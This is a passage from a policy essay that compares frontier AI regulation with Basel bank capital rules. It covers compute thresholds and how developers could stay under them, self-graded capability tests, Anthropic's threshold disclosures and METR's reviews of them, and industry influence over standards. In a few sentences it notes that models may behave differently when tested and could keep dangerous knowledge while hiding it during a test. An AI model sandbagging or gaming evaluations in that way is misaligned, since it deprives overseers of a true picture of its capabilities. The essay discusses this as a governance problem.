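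The Committee let banks keep using their own models but limited how far the models could lower capital requirements, first with the leverage ratio and later with the output floor. Some countries added other limits, such as Sweden's minimum risk weight of 15% for mortgages. Banks objected that such limits would give them less reason to invest in managing risk. Ingves (2014), in *Restoring confidence in banks*, thought this objection reflected poorly on them, since it implied that they would measure their risks properly only if regulators rewarded them with lower requirements. He suggested requiring large banks that lacked good risk management to hold extra capital.

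Supervisors also began to use the Committee's comparisons to pursue banks whose estimates were unusually low. Plosser and Santos warn that this could backfire, because a bank that expects such a comparison may report whatever it thinks the other banks will report. They would rather deter under-reporting with an expected penalty larger than the capital it saves. When they wrote, American banks faced no specified penalty for a credit model that performed badly.

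## How could AI developers stay under a threshold without lowering the danger?

Banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing what to measure and how to measure it, and an AI developer could do the same with training compute or test results. But a compute threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it, because a developer who only wants to save money may use better methods that produce a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold. Audits and penalties can deter a developer from hiding a large training run, but they can't fix a threshold that no longer identifies the most capable models.

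### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

So far, technical progress has weakened compute thresholds more than avoidance has. The clearest sign is Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so the company did not get below the threshold by leaving those out.

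Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic kept its training runs small to escape the laws. The company has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that, although the request may be partly self-interested because a lower threshold would also bind competitors. Saving money on training is reason enough to use less compute.

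The effect on the state laws depends on whom they cover. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model is ever released. One large model is therefore enough to cover the whole company. Kaplan said only that "most" of the year's models were below the threshold, and a reply to backslashN noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the preview version of Mythos, speculates that the model took about 10^27 operations to train, so Anthropic is probably still covered.

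However, many of the duties in SB 53 apply only to models above the threshold. A covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above the threshold, but not when it releases one below it, even if the smaller model is more capable. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. If so, a company already covered by the law would remain covered but have few models to report on, and a new company would never be covered.

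The Californian definition refers to training rather than release, which matters because developers' best models are often months from release. 机器之心 gives figures for three unreleased Anthropic models. The August model predicted text almost as well as Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A rule limited to released models would not have covered any of the three, even though Anthropic's researchers could already use them.

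### Ways round a compute threshold

More efficient training is the best-documented way for a capable model to end up below a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an early case. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. That month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations that would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

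Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It is common, but its use to avoid a threshold is still only a prediction. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a 2024 paper by the lawyer Zach Harned, describes how this might work under the EU AI Act. A company trains a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in Europe, and instead sells a student trained with fewer. The European Commission could still designate the student based on its capabilities. California's definition would still cover the company because it had trained the teacher, but it might not cover a different company that bought the teacher's answers and trained the student on them.

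A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, as OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 and Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed soon after. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested counting this computation towards a threshold too. That is hard because a model has no fixed total: one customer may pay for a few seconds of reasoning and another for several days. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if models learn continuously while in use, counting all of that computation as training would eventually put almost any popular model above the threshold.

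Other companies can build on a released model, as the coding company Cursor did when it based one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Harned cites researchers who combined six open models and got better results than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat responses, although each of the six took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California counts later modifications towards a model's total, but a company that downloads an open model may not know how much compute went into the original. If the first developer stays below the threshold and the second can't calculate the total, it's possible that neither will report anything.

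Ball and Ramakrishnan also predicted disputes over what counts as training compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if generating the data counts and 8 × 10^25 if it doesn't. Similar questions arise when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or when an experimental technique uses a lot of compute and improves nothing. Each question has several reasonable answers, and two states with the same threshold could choose different ones. Companies would then have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

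The known examples all have ordinary commercial explanations, but this may change as the rules become more demanding. Banks used conduits when doing so saved capital, whereas developers gain little by avoiding current state laws, which mostly require them to publish documents and report incidents. If a law required several weeks of outside testing before release, developers would probably plan their training runs around its threshold.

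A threshold based on perplexity would be easier to evade deliberately than one based on compute, as Kaplan warned. According to 机器之心, the methods he lists include adjusting how training slows down near the end and giving the model an extra objective besides predicting text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the simpler example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could still do almost everything else.

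Kaplan argues that a developer loses nothing by making its model's perplexity worse, because customers don't pay for good perplexity. To lower a score for general capability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. The same reasoning explains why banks could so easily skew their internal models, because a bank that lowered its estimate of a borrower's chance of default kept the same loan and the same interest.

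### Developers that grade their own models

Capability thresholds leave much more to the developer's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers then compare the two groups' success rates.

Suppose 5 of 25 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 25 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 12 percentage points, from 20% to 32%, which is a relative increase of 60%. But a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. If the threshold refers to "meaningful" help, the developer could defend either the conclusion that the model provides it or the conclusion that it doesn't. The developer also chose the number of novices, how long they had and how hard to push the model for useful answers.

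A bank has similar freedom with its internal models, but its supervisor must approve them first. A developer's tests need no approval unless a law requires it. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem bank supervisors never had with loans.

A developer can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its commitments to pause. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The argument about competitors resembles American bankers' objection to meeting higher capital requirements before Japanese banks did, but Anthropic could amend its own policy without having to persuade Congress, as the bankers did.

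### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research, and an outside evaluator has repeatedly checked the company's judgement of it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the company's automated tests in this area that they could no longer rule out dangerous ability. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the company's report on the model, which includes estimates that it raised productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%.

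Anthropic concluded that month that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised a survey of the model's use for its small sample and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

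In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

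METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

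On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy applies the threshold to a speed-up the company observes or expects. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This let the company accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

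The August statement matched the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR's estimate was no more precise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. An honest analyst could therefore put Anthropic on either side of a threshold of two.

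Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by the research group Epoch AI. According to an online reference entry, *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal. So, as with a bank's internal model, outsiders can't reproduce the scores. They also can't compare them directly with the public index's scores.

The evidence of motive is far weaker here than in the bank studies, which compared many banks and found that risk estimates fell when capital was short. The Anthropic case involves one company and a few reports, and Anthropic itself supplied the data that METR used to criticise it. The company probably had less to lose by admitting that it had met the threshold, because its rewritten policy had dropped the old commitments to pause. A threshold that stopped a profitable release would test its candour more.

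### Would the banking remedies work?

An AI version of the output floor would limit how far a developer's own assessment could fall below a standard one. A public body could run the same tests on every frontier model, and a developer could place its model no more than one tier below the result. If these tests put a model in the strictest of three tiers and the developer's own assessment put it in the lowest, the developer would have to apply the middle tier's safeguards. Developers could still use what they know about their own models, but they would gain less from a generous self-assessment.

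Such a floor would only be as good as the common test. Opus 4.6 shows how quickly a model can outgrow a test, so the public body would need to replace its tests often and keep some of them secret. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the test. If it measured coding ability, this would make the models less attractive to customers. Developers would lose little business if it measured knowledge of biological weapons, but a model that had really lost this knowledge would be safer. The danger would remain if the model kept the knowledge and didn't show it during the test.

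Publishing the developer's result beside the outside one would be easier, because a developer can publish a range of estimates without explaining how it trains its models. In August, readers would have seen both Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's 1.97, and could have asked about the difference. But they could not have decided who was right from the numbers alone, since Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's best evidence. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that this left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

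The terms of outside review have improved, although the companies still set them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to that assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It accepted no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

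Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. This would be closer to bank supervision, in which officials examine confidential records, but a bank, unlike these developers, can't choose its supervisor or end the arrangement. Legislation is taking longer. California has passed a scheme to certify independent AI auditors, but its registry need not be fully working until January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. By comparison, Anthropic released at least five new Claude models between June and November 2026.

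Compute thresholds have to be updated as technology improves, because audits can't fix an outdated one. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. Anthropic's proposed reduction from 10^26 to 10^25 would help for a while. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, they will cancel out a tenfold reduction in about two and a half years.

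It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Transformer argued for raising it as models grow, so that only the few companies at the frontier have to pay for testing. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. A falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies. Adding a revenue test, as the American states do, spares them the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous.

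Mehta would base the ordinary requirement on a model's recent record instead of a single cut-off. A developer can stop just short of a fixed cut-off, but it gains less from timing one result when earlier results also count. Because the record is slow to reflect changes, Mehta adds an exception that tightens controls at once if a model reaches a dangerous capability the regulator has named in advance. This is sensible, though developers would still have a reason to avoid triggering the exception.

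The closest AI counterpart to the leverage ratio would be a limit or reporting requirement based on all the compute a company uses. Suppose a developer trains five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. None reaches 10^26, but together they take 4.5 × 10^26, before counting the compute used for experiments and for generating artificial data. A company-wide total would include all of this, so splitting up training runs would not help the developer stay under the threshold. It would also measure the resource that Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important in AI research.

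Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the disclosures that such a rule would need. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between serving customers, improving capabilities and other work, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. They want to limit the share for capabilities research to slow AI development, but a regulator could instead use the same figures to decide which companies to examine.

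Dividing compute by purpose would bring back the problem of risk weights, since a company could relabel capabilities research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and outside customers, but would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Counting everything would be harder to evade, but it would share the leverage ratio's weakness, because a company would gain nothing by moving compute from dangerous research to harmless uses. As in banking, a limit on the total would work best as a backstop to a measure that accounts for risk.

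### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or on compute, rather than the properties of its models. The law could then cover all of the company's frontier AI work, including how it protects new algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They note that the United States already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

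For large developers, this would address most of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A company would stay covered if it found a better algorithm, distilled a small model from a large one or let its models reason for longer. Nobody would need to decide which failed experiments belonged to a training run. The American state laws partly take this approach by adding a revenue test, but they still require at least one model above 10^26. Mehta's proposal also has a tier for developers whose failure would affect the whole AI sector. This tier is based on the surcharge for the largest banks and doesn't depend on any single model.

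Developers might copy banks' use of conduits by placing their riskiest training in a separate company that they funded and effectively controlled but did not own. To prevent this, the law would have to combine the spending of companies under common control, and take into account who directs the research and who can use the resulting model. Banks avoided a similar accounting rule, introduced after Enron, by selling a small share of the risk to outsiders. A precise ownership test in an AI law would encourage developers to look for a similar way around it.

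A law that identifies the right companies must still specify what they have to do. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, even though OpenAI is one of the companies the law was written for. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties would still concern particular models, so a company-based law would need capability tests and someone to check them.

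Small developers are the hardest cases for such a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan assumed that frontier systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and come from only five to ten American companies. If training keeps getting cheaper, a company with modest spending could eventually build a model as dangerous as today's best. backslashN drew this conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and warned that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous training elsewhere. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which might still be more than 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. Company-based regulation is therefore a good first choice while the most dangerous models come from a few rich developers, but a regulator would need evidence about smaller developers to know when that had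 changed.

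## How much do the regulated companies shape the rules?

Whoever writes an AI safety rule will need the developers' help to define its tests, because developers know most about how their models behave. The Basel Committee had a similar problem in the 1990s, when large banks persuaded it to let them calculate capital requirements with their own models. The banks argued that these models measured risk more accurately than the regulators' formulas. The argument had some merit because Basel I's risk weights were crude, but the change was also likely to greatly reduce the capital that the largest banks had to hold.

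### From a standard formula to the banks' own models

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed capital charges for market risk, the risk that the bonds, shares and currencies a bank trades will change in price. Every bank would have used the same standard method. The Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) lists the industry's main objections: the method gave banks no credit for better ways of measuring risk, gave them too little credit for spreading risk across markets, and did not fit the systems they already used.

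In 1994 the Committee tested the alternative by giving fifteen banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and asking each to estimate how much it could lose over ten days. The answers varied widely, partly because some banks had misread parts of the portfolio and some used cruder methods for options. Even after the Committee allowed for this, only slightly more than half of the answers were close together. It nonetheless found the results "sufficiently reassuring" and in April 1995 proposed letting banks use their models, under conditions. The head of one American bank lobby called the proposal "a great step forward" in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*.

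The final rule followed in January 1996. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the models option as a response to "the industry's request". But the banks did not get everything they wanted. Many objected to multiplying their own estimate by three to get the capital requirement. The Committee kept the multiplier because models handle extreme events poorly and the past is an unreliable guide to the future. It also kept a floor under the charge for risks tied to a single issuer, after banks produced little evidence that their models captured those risks in bonds. In return, banks won more freedom to assume that losses in one market would not coincide with losses in another.

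The rule applied to only about 25 big American banks and a few smaller ones. But in 1995, American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting* pointed out that the rule could set a precedent for much more of the industry. Within a few years, the Committee was considering the same idea for loans.

### The Institute of International Finance and Basel II

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for large international banks, began pressing for the use of internal models for loans in November 1997. According to Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" in September 1998, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft of Basel II, in 1999, gave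 the idea only a few paragraphs.

The IIF kept lobbying in private and in public, and by mid-2000 every member of the Committee had come to agree with it. The second draft, in 2001, set out the approach in detail. Small banks and several developing countries then objected that only the largest banks could afford the models and would gain an advantage from them. An official trial calculation in 2006 supported their objection. Capital requirements fell by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced approach and rose by 1.7% for banks on the standardised one, although the Committee had aimed to keep total capital in the system at least as high as before.

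Lall finds the same pattern in the rules for securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells claims on them. The 1999 draft gave the safest claims a risk weight of 20%. After the industry complained, the Committee cut this to 7% for banks on the advanced approach and left it at 20% for the rest. On 100 million francs of these claims, a large bank would need 560,000 francs of capital and a small one would need 1.6 million. Such claims were among the assets that lost the most value in the financial crisis.

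### Did early access decide the outcome?

Lall's explanation is timing. Once officials have worked on a proposal and banks have bought systems to fit it, changing it becomes harder every year, so the groups that get involved first have the most influence. They are first because they know what the drafters are planning, usually through personal contacts. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee when it wrote Basel I, helped to found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired it from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara. By contrast, an official of an American association of small banks told Lall that by the time it got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone". When five developing countries protested in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

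According to the theory, early access matters most when the drafters do not need approval from anyone at home who understands the subject. If a well-informed legislature has to ratify the agreement, latecomers can still undo it.

Some details fit the theory less well. Lall links the Committee's 1995 change of mind on market risk to an informal dialogue that Dallara and the Committee's chairman at the time, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, agreed to start in March of that year. But the Committee had already tested banks' models in the second half of 1994, so the industry's written objections to the 1993 draft probably mattered more. Small banks also had public notice of the plan for loans in 1999, although they may not have had the staff to work out what a few paragraphs would lead to. And large banks won some concessions late. The Committee dropped a proposed charge for credit derivatives in September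 2001, three years after it announced the review, and it was still cutting the securitisation weights after that. Getting involved early evidently helped, but large banks could also change a text that was supposed to be fixed.

Kevin Young doubts that "capture" is the right word. In *Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012), he drew on archives and interviews and found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the drafting of Basel II but often failed to turn it into influence. When they did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. He found that conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign worked, and that no single condition was enough for success.

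The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Lall examined the provisions on which the Committee missed its own aims, where successful lobbying is most likely to be found. Young studied lobbying campaigns, including ones that failed, so he is probably the better guide to how often lobbying works, while Lall is better on what the banks gained when it did. For the banks, a few victories on the most important provisions could outweigh many defeats.

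Basel III is weaker evidence of large banks' influence than Lall suggested. He argued that the G20's leaders sped up reform after the crisis, but that large banks regained control once the drafting went back to the Committee in 2010. His evidence was the leverage ratio and the surcharge on the largest banks, neither of which looked likely to become binding when he wrote. Both have since become requirements. In a later article, *Policy takers or policy makers?*, Young argued that the crisis had damaged many of the industry's usual lobbying tools.

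American banks showed in 2023 that a late campaign can also succeed. That July, their regulators proposed a version of the last part of Basel III that would have considerably raised the largest banks' capital requirements. The banks' trade associations ran television advertisements against it, warned that mortgages and business loans would cost more, and prepared to sue. In September 2024, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said he would recommend roughly halving the increase for the largest banks.

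The banks were fighting a published text, so they did not need early access. The episode fits Lall's condition quite well, since the rule faced public comment, congressional hearings and possibly a court challenge. It is hard to say how much of the retreat was the banks' doing, because housing and civil rights groups had also objected to how the proposal treated mortgages.

### Lobbying, expertise and shared assumptions

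People use "capture" to mean several different things, and a remedy for one may not address another. The simplest is lobbying, in which a company presses officials to change a rule in its favour. If lobbying works, we would expect officials' positions to match the interests of particular companies, especially when a rule would hurt those companies more than their foreign competitors.

In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) tracked the positions that British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators took on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III. The Committee does not publish its members' positions, so they relied largely on leaks to a trade publication, which they checked against speeches and official documents. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. Opposition was stronger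 when foreign banks didn't object to the proposal. Small banks' views made no difference, even where small banks together had more of the market.

In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, who oversaw bank supervision at the Bundesbank, called output floors "a reasonable approach", but in November 2016 he named avoiding a floor as one of Germany's two main aims in the negotiations. Germany's largest banks stood to need more capital under a floor. Dombret may have wanted to protect the German financial system, but Haselmann and colleagues doubt that this motive explains why regulators generally backed their largest banks, because regulators did not back them more strongly where those banks were more important to the economy.

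Haselmann and colleagues link the weakening of proposals to the Committee's need for unanimity, and count 11 of the 30 as diluted in some way. Most proposals were not diluted, which is closer to Young's account than to Lall's.

Even without pressure from industry, officials can rely on companies' expertise because they have no way to check what they are told. Their decisions should then change once they have their own evidence. The Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* hints at this kind of deference. After testing the banks' models, the Committee reported a "heightened appreciation" of how fast the industry was changing and how much banks were spending to keep up.

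But dependence doesn't explain the level of capital in Basel III. The IIF estimated that raising requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the main rich economies by 3.1% by 2015. The Committee's own study with the FSB put the loss at 0.38% over five years. The Committee had independent evidence that higher capital would reduce output only slightly, but it chose a minimum that Bank of England economists later thought should have been at least twice as high. Dependence can also be partly a choice. TNI's *Banking on Public Power*, an essay from a campaigning research institute, stresses that policymakers chose the IIF as their main contact.

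Capture through shared assumptions is the hardest kind to prove, because officials who have the same training as bankers, or used to be bankers, may sincerely agree with them. One sign would be officials taking the industry's side without being pressed, or failing to ask a question that would occur to an outsider. The carry-over of value-at-risk models into Basel II may well be an example. In early 1999 Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that on five days of a single quarter its trading losses had exceeded the level it expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. The International Monetary Fund had just criticised such models for neglecting extreme events. According to Lall, nobody on the Committee questioned their continued use.

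Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators who had worked at large banks were the most likely to side with those banks. That could reflect a shared outlook, old loyalties or the hope of another job, and the data don't show which. Publishing a record of officials' meetings would expose lobbying, but it would do little about officials who already agree with the companies or who can't run their own tests.

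### Standards proposed by AI developers

AI developers are already well placed in the bodies that draft standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists more than half a dozen bodies that the company helped to found or takes part in. One is the new Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria for assessing AI systems. Others include the international standards organisations' joint committee on AI and a consortium led by the US government's standards institute. On Lall's theory, this early presence should give developers more influence later, though Young's findings show that taking part does not prove influence.

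In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. According to SiliconANGLE, he hoped it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race. The idea had come up at a G7 summit in France, where executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders. These companies had better access at the drafting stage than the IIF had in 1997.

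OpenAI gave some more detail on 21 September. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to build on existing national AI safety institutes, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a central role. The standards would cover how to measure AI's part in AI research, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI said they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to adopt them.

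The Basel standards also have no legal force, so lacking legal force is not in itself a sign of capture. But the Basel Committee's members do promise to adopt the standards they agree on.

OpenAI has asked for more regulation at home. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. He also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out a large gap in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. By contrast, a bank can't use an internal model for its capital requirement until the supervisor approves it,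 however long that takes.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' most concrete plan is to create their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three developers wanted to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards, and no launch had been reported by early December.

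The three companies based the plan on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, but left out federal oversight, one of FINRA's main features. They had wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A federal agency can overrule FINRA if it is too lenient with brokers, but only the companies that set up the Standards Authority could overrule it.

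Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam. The Brookings analysts would accept the companies' offer of standards only if the results were enforceable, a condition that would rule out the Authority in its present form.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and thinks the real argument is about who draws them up and who benefits. Small banks made much the same complaint about Basel II in 2001, but by then the Committee had made its decision, whereas Gomez spoke before the Authority existed.

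His complaint also shows why a company's support for strict rules is weak evidence of public spirit. A $10 million test is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a small competitor. Lehane answers that the requirements should apply only to a handful of rich laboratories. That would protect start-ups, but a company trying to catch up would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

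### Knowledge and speed

The companies have two good arguments for taking the lead: they have the knowledge and the money. Demis Hassabis, whose July proposal inspired the Authority, wants industry to provide most of the funding because a testing body needs very good engineers and a lot of computing power, both of which governments have found hard to afford. But the British and American government institutes already test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Industry could also fund the testing body without controlling it if the law set the fee and a public body hired the staff.

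The other argument for a voluntary body is that it could start work in months, while Congress has yet to pass a binding rule. Lehane presents industry standards as a complement to mandatory ones and admits that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" today. Common standards would probably improve on that, even without enforcement, because outsiders could at least compare developers' results.

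Banks' supporters also argued that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, as banks had with Basel II. *Basel II through the eyes of Rousseau*, an article in the trade press, said that many firms had made a lot of money getting round Basel I but now had "more of an incentive" to comply. The later studies of German and American loans give this argument little support, because banks short of capital still skewed their risk estimates in their own favour under the rules that large banks had asked for.

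If the Authority launches, its first tests will probably later appear in official rules, much as the market-risk models of 1996 prepared the way for Basel II. Regulators in a hurry will have working tests available, and developers will have already built their systems around them. This forecast depends on officials writing the rules with little scrutiny from legislators. It would be less likely if Congress took up the details, or if other developers organised early enough to offer rival tests.

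Disagreement within the industry may also limit what any one company can get, as it did in the campaigns Young studied. The rules Dario Amodei favours are closer to those for aircraft than the rules Altman favours, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses the warnings about catastrophe as unscientific. There would be less of this disagreement within the Authority, because its three founders already agree that they want such a body.

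### A regulator with political aims

Keeping companies at a distance from the rules creates a different risk, that a government will use its safety powers to reward friends or punish critics. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Neither case is evidence of a political motive, and both could have had sound security reasons. But officials who can take a product off the market at short notice have a great deal of power over the company that makes it.

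Political abuse would look different from capture by industry. The regulator might treat two similar models differently, refuse to give technical reasons, or ask for concessions unrelated to safety. These signs would be hard to spot if the test results were secret, as they often have to be when the tests cover biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Basel Committee's independence from politicians offers some protection against this kind of abuse. But Lall argues that the same independence let banks influence the rules, and that elected leaders had to demand tougher ones after the crisis. An AI regulator will face the same trade-off. It could reduce both risks by publishing its criteria before it tests a model, giving written reasons that a court can review, and having another country's institute repeat the most important tests. A company could then challenge a decision it thought was political,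 and outsiders could challenge one that seemed too generous to the company.

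## What happens when each country writes the standard into its own law?

Countries often change a Basel standard when they write it into national law. Some drop provisions that their banks dislike, some exempt banks below a certain size, and some wait to see what a rival country does. The Basel Committee's reviews of its members' rules are a good public record of these changes. AI has no agreed international standard, but the European Union and several American states now regulate the same few developers under laws that differ in similar ways.

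### How the Committee grades its members

A review team compares a country's rules with the Basel text and meets the country's officials and some of its banks. For the capital standards, it grades each of up to 14 components, such as the internal ratings-based approach, and then gives an overall grade. The Basel Committee published the results for the two largest banking markets on the same day in December 2014, in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014).

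| Grade | Meaning | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet every minimum provision | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | Only minor provisions are missing | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | Key provisions are missing | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | The lowest grade | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU got its lowest mark for its rules on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A derivative loses value if the other party becomes less creditworthy, and Basel III requires banks to hold capital against that loss. The EU exempted many contracts with governments, pension funds and non-financial companies.

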